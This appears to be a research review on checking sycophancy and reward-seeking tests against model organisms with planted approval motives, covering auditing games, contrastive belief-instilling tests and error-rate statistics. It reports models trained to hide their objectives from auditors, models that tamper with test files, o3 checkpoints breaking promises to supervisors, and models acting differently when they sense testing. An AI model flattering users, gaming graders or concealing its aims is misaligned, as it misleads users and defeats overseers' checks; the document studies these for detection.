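# Scoring tests for sycophancy on models with a planted approval motive: error rates, implant strength and sample size

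## What is being tested, and why the answer must be known in advance

Sycophancy in language models means telling users what they want to hear. For example, a model may abandon a correct answer to a chemistry question and accept the user's wrong one when the user objects, or praise a weak business plan because the user wrote it. Developers measure sycophancy before they release a model, and researchers have built many tests for it. To find out how accurate a test is, they run it on models with a deliberately planted drive to win approval and on models without one. Because they know in advance which models have the drive, they can measure how often the test misses it and how often it flags a model that lacks it.

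Why anyone should go to that trouble depends on a distinction between what a model does and why it does it.

### Behaviour and motive

Most researchers define sycophancy by behaviour alone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that the word historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, and so presupposed an agenda. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and kept the behavioural definition because researchers can seldom observe intent directly.

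Sycophancy itself covers several loosely related behaviours. Of those 70 papers, 44 studied models openly giving in to users on a checkable fact, while only one covered models quietly lowering their standards to suit a user's supposed ability. Different tests can therefore give opposite results. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of caving in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social validation in personal advice.

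An approval motive is a disposition to do what a user, a grader or a reward model will rate highly, even when this is against the real interest of the user or the developer. A reward model is an AI system trained to imitate human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use its scores to decide which of a chatbot's responses to reinforce. Calling the disposition a "motive" does not imply that the model has feelings. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition for the case of graders. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers would change its behaviour. This covers both models that seek approval as an end in itself and models that seek it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification.

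When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that simply does as intended give the same answers. An approval motive can therefore produce excellent behaviour as long as approval and helpfulness agree. The researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrated this problem in 2021 with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term; and Schemers, who have plans of their own. The child can judge them only by a work trial the child designs, and all three kinds can pass it. Cotra defines Sycophants by their motive, so in this report's terms a Cotra Sycophant is a model with an approval motive, however good its answers look.

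A model can also behave sycophantically without an approval motive. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a user's claim in favour of a particular wrong option. In one condition, the model was told that the user would see its answer. In the other, it was told that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user could not reply. Both prompts stated that only factual correctness counted. The user's claim shifted answers toward the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions. The models followed the same false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give assertions in the prompt too much weight, whoever makes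 them.

That result counts against the idea that the models were trying to please a watching user. Approval-based training could still have instilled a habit that persists whoever is watching, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes this explanation less likely. It applied three sycophancy benchmarks at successive stages of training in open models, and found the behaviour significantly established by the end of pre-training and supervised finetuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences, the stage usually blamed, often added little or nothing. A high sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of an approval motive.

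### What a low score can mean

A low score is also hard to interpret, especially after corrective training. If a developer finds a model sycophantic, trains against the behaviour and then sees the score fall, Cotra's account allows two explanations. The model may have become a Saint, or it may have learned to hide its sycophancy. If it hides it well enough, an observer has no clear way to tell which happened.

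Højmark and colleagues explain why training a model not to flatter might leave its reward-seeking in place. Training acts on outputs, so a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader now wants gets the same reward as one without that motive. The model may have learned only that graders dislike flattery, and kept its disposition to please them.

A model may also score low on sycophancy because it is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models switched to a suggested answer when half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still switched only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. System prompts against sycophancy lowered both rates. *Sycophancy Suppression Can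 Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which models that yielded less to bare pressure could also become less willing to accept real evidence, often even when the training aimed at both goals at once.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows how hard it is to choose among these readings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published with its release in June, reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but a slight rise in "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging or dismissive ones. It also reports that the model remarks on being under evaluation significantly more than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations largely separate tests from real use. Someone could find some evidence here for real reform, stubbornness or concealment, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of the model's awareness of being tested on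 its behaviour.

Tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, provide some direct evidence against concealment. Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to awareness of being tested and reran its sycophancy evaluation. Scores stayed near zero, no different from those under comparable random interventions. A model that flattered users whenever it thought nobody was testing it should have shown more sycophancy. However, in a separate blackmail scenario, the same technique reduced unspoken awareness of the test without removing it. And a model that still had an approval motive would avoid flattery even in ordinary conversation if it had learned that people dislike it everywhere.

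So nobody can say with confidence which reading is right for a production model, meaning one trained for use rather than for an experiment. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether a test that passed the model was correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose motive is known. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, and they call the planted trait its implant.

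### A model built to want high scores

The founding example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette.

They then taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, using a technique now called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In SDF, the trainers generate a large body of invented text that states the chosen claims as fact, and after training on it, the model treats the claims as true. Here the text was written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and kept the other 5 out of that training.

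The finished model also exploited the 5, as well as new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time. The only link between an omelette with chocolate and the other behaviours is the model's belief that reward models rate them all highly. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain the other five. The label "approval motive" therefore rests on an experimental result as well as on what the trainers hoped to plant. The researchers then trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

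Four teams then audited the model for concerning behaviour without knowing how it had been trained. After some open-ended work, each team was given one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents about reward-model errors. The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more readable features. In a later check, an ordinary semantic search of the training data found the same documents just as well.

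Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since this was one experiment with four teams and a real model's faults may not come from a single, distinct set of documents. The game also gives only a little information about misses and none about false alarms, because all four teams examined the same implanted model and none received a clean one.

Few outsiders could work with that model, so in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and released the result. They used the same synthetic documents, then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using reinforcement learning. This version also exploited errors that the researchers had held out of training. A variant trained only to imitate high-scoring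 answers generalized less well to the held-out errors, which shows that the same documents and the same aim do not guarantee the same implant.

At every stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. Adapters can be stacked, and removing them restores the starting model, which makes organisms easier to build and to compare with the original. To measure how often the model exploited an error, they used an LLM judge, a second language model that labels whether each response shows the behaviour. Judges make mistakes, so every rate measured this way reflects both the model's behaviour and the judge's errors.

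The last stage of the replication trained the model to conceal its aims. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to mention reward-model errors. Afterwards the model almost never mentioned them, even when the interrogator was given the secret in advance, but it still exploited the errors at the same rate. This model would therefore pass a test based on what it says about its aims, but would be caught by one that checks whether it exploits the errors.

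### Four outcomes and two error rates

Once researchers know the truth about each model, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval motive planted** | Correct detection | Miss (false negative) |
| **Clean model** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of implanted models. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean models. Many papers instead report sensitivity, which is one minus the false-negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

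In a made-up example, a test flags 15 of 20 implanted models and 2 of 20 clean models. Its false-negative rate is 5/20, or 25%, and its false-positive rate is 2/20, or 10%. Each rate depends only on its own row of the table, so testing another hundred clean models would make the false-positive rate more precise but wouldn't improve the estimate of the false-negative rate. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flagged every model would never miss a planted motive but would also flag every clean model. The Anthropic game filled only the top row, for implanted models. A production model can't go in the table because nobody knows which row it belongs in.

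### Responses, audit runs and models

The numbers in that table are counts of models. Published results are often counts of smaller units, either responses or audit runs, and the three are easy to confuse. A response is one answer to one prompt. An audit run is one complete application of a test or investigation to one model, ending in a verdict. A model is one trained set of weights.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model 100 prompts for each of ten errors, which makes 1,000 responses at each stage of training, all from one model organism. The Anthropic game consisted of four audit runs on one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, needs to be read with the same care, because its result of 41 successes in 64 runs comes from 16 runs on each of four models.

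Sampling more responses gives a more precise estimate of how often one organism misbehaves, and repeating the test gives a better estimate of how much its verdict on that organism varies by chance. Neither measures how well the test would work on another organism, with a different base model or a different set of training documents. A test that flags the same organism in 1,000 runs out of 1,000 has still detected only one organism out of one, so its detection rate across organisms remains highly uncertain.

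The phrase "false positive" slides between units in the same way. An LLM judge that marks a harmless response as sycophantic has made a false positive about a response, which may or may not turn into one about the model. Suppose a test puts 100 prompts to a model and flags it when the judge marks more than 10 of the answers. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a completely clean model will almost never cross that line. If the judge wrongly marks 12%, the same model will cross it about two times in three. (Both figures are illustrative binomial calculations, not measurements of any real judge.)

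## A test for approval-seeking checked on planted motives, step by step

In July 2026 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, published a test for reward-seeking, the form of approval motive in which a model tries to please whatever grades it. Højmark and colleagues first tried the test on three organisms whose targets they had planted. They then applied it to two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. An early version of the test failed, which the researchers discovered because they knew what they had planted.

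### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure reward-seeking as they define it, the researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader. The easiest way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. This worked well on models that they had instructed to favour a particular party, but the results were unstable on ordinary models. With one prompt layout, GPT-5.5 moved towards the grader's stated preference by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a line that tends to make models think about being tested, it moved away from that preference by 9 and 5 points. In some of its written reasoning, the model treated the stated preference as a possible trap.

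They therefore moved the information out of the prompt and into training, using SDF. For each claim they generated about 4,600 fictional documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (word fragments). In one, a screencast script, an engineer tells colleagues that OpenAI's graders reward a certain way of writing Python. The documents describe only what somebody prefers or rewards. They never show an AI model acting on the preference, because a model trained on such examples could simply copy the behaviour.

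The preferences are about whether to build a list in a single expression (a "comprehension") or with a for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. These are matters of coding style with no right answer, so a model has little reason to change its style unless somebody wants it to. The documents attribute the preferences to four parties, which the researchers call authorities: the grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law is included as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

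### How the first version failed

In the first version, each copy of a model learned about only one authority. The score was the difference in style between a copy trained to believe that the authority wanted comprehensions and one trained to believe that it wanted loops. The organisms shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, although an organism built to please OpenAI's leadership should have shifted much more for leadership's preferences than for anyone else's.

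Their written reasoning showed why. After training on documents about an EU regulation that favoured comprehensions, the leadership-pleasing organism reasoned that leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. A model without a motive to please graders could similarly infer that users may want comprehensions if the grader rewards them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also raise the possibility that training on thousands of documents about comprehensions simply makes them more salient.

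The problem would have been much harder to spot on a production model, where the researchers would have seen a large shift towards the grader's preference and could easily have taken it for reward-seeking. The organisms had planted motives, so the researchers knew which authority should have produced the largest shift and could see that the score did not identify it.

### The contrastive score

In the repaired version, the grader and users have opposite preferences. The researchers train copy A on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and copy B on documents in which the preferences are reversed. They match the amount of text about the grader and about users. Both copies are trained on plenty of text about comprehensions and loops, so familiarity should affect them equally. If copy A writes comprehensions, an attempt to give users what they want can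 no longer explain it, because users prefer loops in its training documents.

Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers record how often each writes comprehensions. If those rates are R_A and R_B, the simplest score is

rate gap = R_A − R_B

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The trouble with this score is that it saturates. A model that already writes comprehensions 90% of the time can raise its rate by at most 10 points, however much it cares about the grader. For most comparisons across tasks, the researchers therefore use

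log-odds gap = ln[R_A / (1 − R_A)] − ln[R_B / (1 − R_B)]

The quantity inside each logarithm is the odds, the number of comprehensions per loop, which grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%. At exactly 0% or 100%, the logarithm would be infinite. To prevent this, the researchers replace the raw rate of k comprehensions in n answers with (k + 1)/(n + 2), as though each copy had given one extra answer with a comprehension and one with a loop.

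In an invented example, copy A writes comprehensions in 270 of 300 answers and copy B in 150 of 300, a raw gap of 40 percentage points. After smoothing, the odds are 271 to 31 for copy A and even for copy B, so the log-odds gap is 2.17 − 0 = 2.17. In a second task, where comprehensions come more naturally, copy A writes them 297 times and copy B 270 times. The raw gap is only 9 percentage points, but the log-odds gap is almost the same, at 4.31 − 2.17 = 2.14. In both tasks, switching the grader's preference multiplies the odds of a comprehension by between eight and nine.

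On the log scale, a few answers can change the score a lot when a model almost always or almost never does something. If copy A had written comprehensions all 300 times instead of 297, its log-odds would have been 5.71 instead of 4.31, so three answers would have moved the score by 1.4. Højmark and colleagues had this problem with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one evaluation it almost never wrote code to catch errors, regardless of who preferred such code according to its training documents, and the resulting scores have very wide error ranges.

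### Three organisms with known targets

The researchers built their organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it tasks in which the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things, instructed it to favour one of them, and kept only the runs in which it did. Then they had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen authority appeared as its own aim rather than an order. Finetuning on the rewritten runs produced one organism for each authority.

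Before applying the test, they checked each implant by asking the model organism whom it was trying to please and by observing what it did in 54 new conflicts of the kind it had trained on. The table shows the results of those checks alongside those of the contrastive test.

| Organism | Named its target when asked | Acted for its target in new conflicts | Contrastive test, short Python tasks | Contrastive test, other three evaluations |
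|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader-pleasing | 99% | 67% | Favours the grader over every rival | Favours the grader over every rival |
| User-pleasing | 82% | 72% | Favours users over every rival | Slightly favours the grader over users in all three |
| Leadership-pleasing | 94% | 70% | Favours leadership over every rival | Favours leadership over every rival |

On the short Python tasks, the test recovered every planted target. When the researchers set the grader against users, for instance, the grader-pleasing organism showed a rate gap of 81 points on comprehensions. The other three evaluations were harder. One asked the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed, one mixed coding with an ethical dilemma, and one used longer programming exercises.

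Three organisms, each tested against three rivals on four evaluations, give 36 log-odds gaps, of which 33 favour the planted target. (This count is not the researchers' own.) The three exceptions, with gaps between −0.1 and −0.5, all come from the user-pleasing organism with the grader as the rival. Because the 36 gaps come from only three organisms, they are weak evidence of how the test would do on a fourth.

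Højmark and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the organism rather than the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader in all four evaluations, so this organism's training had to overcome a bias that helped the grader-pleasing organism. Training moved the gap towards users every time, but not far enough. In preliminary experiments, more varied training data and more passes through it reduced the grader's advantage further.

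They also describe the user-pleasing implant as the weakest of the three, but their evidence is mixed. It was the weakest judging by what the organisms said when asked, but at least as strong as the others judging by what they did in new conflicts, although 54 trials are too few to tell 72% from 67%. The test still put the grader slightly ahead in three evaluations out of four, even though this separate check showed that the implant worked. The implant may have carried over poorly to those tasks, but a threshold of zero would have missed it in those three evaluations.

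This weakness matters for measuring sycophancy, which usually means pleasing users. Even the successful result bears on sycophancy only indirectly. The "users" in the documents are the worldwide community of developers who work with coding assistants, and a model could care about their general preferences without flattering the person it is talking to. A reader of Højmark and colleagues' forum post asked whether the method could measure sycophancy, and they replied that they thought it could but that they had not explored its generality much.

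The test's extra finetuning on documents also weakens the implant. Afterwards, the model organisms acted for their targets in only 37% to 46% of the new conflicts, down from about 70%, though they still favoured the planted target roughly three times as often as either alternative. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that, after this kind of finetuning, between 2% and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses could end in gibberish and some models did worse on general benchmarks. The researchers discard garbled responses before scoring, but the score still comes from an altered copy of the model they want to know about.

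### Models that someone else trained to cheat

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research supplied two more models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for an outside check. It had trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the automated tests. Both models learned to tamper with the test files, a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

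Nobody had planted a wish to please graders in these models. A model could cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any beliefs about who is grading it. The researchers expected models with more general ways of cheating to be more reward-seeking. The right answer is therefore less certain than with the organisms, but this check has the advantage that the test's designers did not make the models.

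On the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b is consistent with Redwood's independent impression that its gpt-oss-120b model responded to the training faster and reasoned more explicitly about reward.

This agreement is the closest the validation comes to showing that a stronger motive gives a higher score. But it involves only two models, which had different starting points, and it relies on an impression of implant strength when a measurement is needed. The documents were also all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

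The other evaluations mostly pointed in the same direction. The main exception was Kimi K2.5, whose gaps were small or negative in the promise-keeping evaluation. In the runs about catching errors, Kimi K2.5 and its reward-hacking version mentioned the invented preferences in only about 1% of their reasoning. Højmark and Scheurer say it is common for a model to answer direct questions about the implanted facts correctly but fail to use them during a task. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the model has no motive to please the grader, or that it didn't recall the grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they acknowledge that they could not easily tell these cases apart on a new model.

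### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers next turned to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, but the researchers expected more training to make the model more reward-seeking, because a model that tracks what its grader wants will score well on almost any task.

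For each checkpoint they finetuned 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, every style choice and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, with an estimated probability of essentially 1. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little.

The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and in the promise-keeping evaluation. It was less certain on the longer programming exercises, where the probability of a rise was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the rival. In the ethical-dilemma evaluation, the gap between the grader and users more likely fell than rose.

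The late checkpoint mentioned the invented documents more often than the early one, and that alone might explain its higher score. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled an authority's preference. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival, but on each of ten evaluations the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

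The prompt-based version of the test showed no such rise on the same models. Højmark and colleagues trust the document-based result because the later checkpoint reasoned more about being tested, which could distort its response to a preference stated in the prompt. That explanation is reasonable, but their judgement that the prompt-based version failed depends partly on their expectation that reward-seeking would increase, and there was no planted motive to check that judgement against.

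In the experiment with the most striking result, the researchers replaced the style preferences with a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the promise-keeping evaluation, the model can finish its task only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then using it.

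| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers report these results as rates. Converted to log-odds for illustration, the gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2. The researchers found the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late, in an evaluation that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

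These figures also show why it matters to compare the two copies with each other. On the early checkpoint, finetuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, even with the set in which the grader rewards finishing at all costs. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Anyone who compared only the copy trained on the finish-at-all-costs set with the original checkpoint would have concluded that the model moved away from what the grader rewards. Comparing the two copies removes much of this shared effect.

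Each percentage comes from about 300 responses by a single finetuned copy. To see how much results vary between finetuning runs, the researchers trained five copies in one setting, using a smaller model and an older recipe. The final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation is probably larger because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, but a four-point range is far smaller than a 78-point gap.

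### Why these scores are not yet verdicts

Højmark and colleagues score models but set no threshold above which a model counts as reward-seeking, so they have no false-positive or false-negative rate to report. Their error ranges cover only the variation among responses from the same finetuned copies.

Their figures suggest that a single threshold would be hard to set. On comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b has an average gap of 33 points and the Kimi K2.5 reward hacker has one of 15. Any threshold low enough to flag the Kimi reward hacker would also flag the original gpt-oss-120b. Nobody knows whether that would be a false alarm, because gpt-oss-120b's ordinary training may have left it somewhat reward-seeking. An unmodified model is therefore not automatically a clean control, a problem discussed in the next section.

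The organisms give a little evidence about false alarms. The leadership-pleasing organism sided with leadership against the grader in all four evaluations, so the test doesn't favor the grader for every model. But the user-pleasing organism sided slightly with the grader in three of the four. That result counts as a false alarm if the test is for seeking the grader's approval, and as a miss if it is for seeking users' approval.

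The test was more dependable for comparing versions of the same model. Training an organism to please users moved its score towards users in every evaluation, and training models to cheat generally moved their scores towards the grader. This kind of comparison requires earlier checkpoints, which a developer may have. An outside auditor who has only the finished model would need some other way to decide what score is high.

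Even a reliable result would not show why a model seeks approval. The test does not separate terminal reward-seekers, which seek approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which use it to protect another goal. The difference would matter once oversight ended, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep behaving well. All three organisms learned from reasoning that presented pleasing their authority as an aim in itself, so the study did not check whether the test would detect an instrumental motive.

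## Choosing and verifying the implanted and clean models

An error rate is measured by comparing a test's verdicts with labels for which models have the motive, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict look like an error. An unmodified model's label can be doubtful, as it was for the original gpt-oss-120b. An implanted model's label can also be wrong if the implant failed, if the trainers planted a habit without a motive, or if the training damaged the model in ways that the test detects instead of the motive.

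### Five classes of model

A thorough check uses four classes of model whose labels researchers can defend. Researchers often also have a fifth class whose label nobody knows.

| Class | How researchers make it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Leave the starting model as it is | No added motive |
| Sham-trained control | Put the starting model through the same training with neutral content | No added motive, but similar side effects of training |
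| Implanted organism | Train the motive in | Motive present, if a separate check confirms it |
| Masked organism | Train an implanted organism not to show its implant under testing | Motive present, if it still shows somewhere outside the test |
| Organism after corrective training | Train an implanted organism to stop being sycophantic | Unknown |

The untouched model is the easiest negative to obtain. When the implant is a LoRA adapter, removing the adapter is certain to remove the implant. Each AuditBench organism therefore has an exact negative, which is the same model without its adapter.

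Taking out the adapter also removes every side effect of the training, so a test that flags the organism and passes the untouched model may have detected either the motive or signs of recent finetuning. A sham-trained control helps separate these explanations, because a test that also flags the control is probably reacting to the training.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a control that comes close to this. They trained a small Qwen model to endorse users' flawed arguments, but only when its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) says that nobody reviews its answers. They trained the control on the same user messages and the same kinds of system prompt, but always with answers that point out the flaw, which keeps the subject and format the same. However, the control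 had only half as many training examples, and these taught it to correct users, so a test might separate the two models partly because the control had become unusually frank. A stricter sham would match the amount of training and use material unrelated to approval.

Masked organisms are harder to label because the masking can hide the evidence for the label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask how anyone can verify a planted belief once training has stopped the model from revealing it. They suggest planting beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says about itself. Sheshadri and colleagues took a similar approach in AuditBench. They froze the adapter that held the behaviour and trained a second one to stop the model from confessing to it, including examples of the behaviour so that the model would keep it. They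 could still measure the behaviour directly afterwards.

Kane and colleagues' sycophantic model hides the behaviour itself. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing it out without the system prompt used in training, such as writing the first words of the model's answer, but the model and its control still showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. The researchers can bring it out with the training prompt, which an auditor wouldn't know. Anyone using a model that hides its behaviour needs some such way of checking the label that the test itself doesn't use. Otherwise the label and the test's verdict rest on the same evidence, and their agreement proves little.

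No such check can establish that a model is clean after corrective training. The blog post *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* trained a Qwen3-8B model to be sycophantic and then tried several methods of correcting it. The most successful reduced its sycophancy score from 0.447 to 0.166. The post also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the next answer would be sycophantic. At its best layer, the probe did slightly better on the corrected model than on the sycophantic one, scoring 0.877 against 0.853 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another method reduced the sycophancy score almost as much, to 0.169, and a probe trained on the sycophantic model worked about as poorly on the resulting model as on the original Qwen model.

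The paper warns that a model need not use a distinction just because a probe can read it. An honest model might also represent the difference between flattering a user and correcting one. The probe results therefore don't justify labelling the first model "still sycophantic underneath" and the second "cured". Researchers can run their test on corrected models and report the scores, but they shouldn't count the results as hits, misses or false alarms.

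### What "clean" can mean

A model with no implanted motive can still be sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from the raw pretrained model to the released chat model. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and recorded how it changed the probability of each answer. Every pretrained model gave weight to such claims, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. The pretrained models largely lacked the habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects, but every later version had it.

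Researchers usually build organisms from chat models, which on this evidence already have both habits. "Clean" can therefore mean only that nobody added a motive. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the test flags, and some of those flags may be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in AuditBench, where an auditor may get no credit for finding a real fault that was already in the starting model.

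Yao and colleagues also explain how a model can give in more often without caring more about the user's opinion. They measure how far a model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, in log-odds. If this preference is the model's lead, the effect of the user's claim is

push = lead before the claim − lead after the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. In an invented example, a model has a lead of 2.0 and the user's claim has a push of 1.5, so the model keeps its answer. Finetuning on unrelated material then makes the model less confident and reduces its lead to 1.2, so the same push changes its answer. A test that counts changed answers would report more sycophancy, although the claim has no more influence than before. Comparing the organism with a sham-trained control that had lost the same confidence would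 reveal this mistake, which a comparison with the untouched model would miss.

### Checking that the implant took

Researchers need to confirm that an implanted model flatters people before they ask why it does. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each AuditBench model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. All the models built on Llama 3.3 70B showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

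Kane and colleagues set a stricter standard before using AuditBench's smaller models, which are built on Qwen3-14B. They committed in advance to using an organism only if it showed its planted behaviour more than 50% of the time on prompts meant to trigger it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the organism's rate and the original Qwen model's also had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 organisms they screened passed. The six failures included "flattery" and "defer to users", the two most obviously relevant to sycophancy. An organism that gives uncritical praise only to Anthropic researchers passed.

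The failures don't prove that the flattery and deference organisms have no implant. AuditBench's flattery organism is meant to praise users in sensible and appropriate ways, while Kane and colleagues' judge looked for unwarranted praise of poor work. If the starting model already defers to users, that could also leave little room for a 20-point difference. But anyone who had used these two organisms as positives because of their names could not have told whether a negative result meant that the test had missed an implant or that there was none to find. Strict screening also has a drawback, since it leaves only the strongest implants, and most tests will look more sensitive on those.

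*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous paper, shows the risk of labelling a model as implanted without verifying it. The paper compares a Qwen-3 model trained on preferences that rewarded flattery with another trained on ordinary preferences. Their average sycophancy scores were 0.407 and 0.408, yet a probe could identify the flattery-trained model almost perfectly. The paper concludes that this model had internalised a hidden objective that ordinary tests can't detect.

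The more likely explanation is that the training failed to implant the motive. A probe can distinguish two models because they were trained differently, whatever their motives, and the probes in this experiment couldn't predict how sycophantic individual answers were. The behavioural scores are also inconclusive, because the test prompts, which included requests for stories and for sentences built from given words, gave the model little opportunity to flatter anyone. The model shouldn't count as a positive until someone shows in another way that it has the motive.

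### A habit or a motive

A model organism that reliably flatters may have no approval motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind make the equivalent argument about deception by comparing models with animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, has misled its owner. But it may have learned only that whining opens the door, and have no idea what the owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs in order to change what the opponent believes. One could test which description fits the dog by watching whether it changes its approach when the owner is plainly sceptical.

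Ordinary finetuning acts on what a model does, so training a model to deceive may only teach it to give misleading answers, without any intent to create a false belief. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

The same applies to flattery. Half of the AuditBench organisms learned from sample conversations in which an assistant shows the planted behaviour, and a model can copy these without any disposition to seek approval. Testers could check for this motive by telling the organism that a particular user dislikes praise and gives high ratings to blunt criticism. A model with an approval motive should become blunter, while a model with a flattery habit might keep flattering. An ordinary helpful model might also become blunter, so the check would also need cases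 where the answer that wins approval is bad for the user.

Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who plant a belief with synthetic documents still have to find out whether the model believes the documents, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Role-play is a further complication. AuditBench trained its models to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and such a model might flatter users because the character does.

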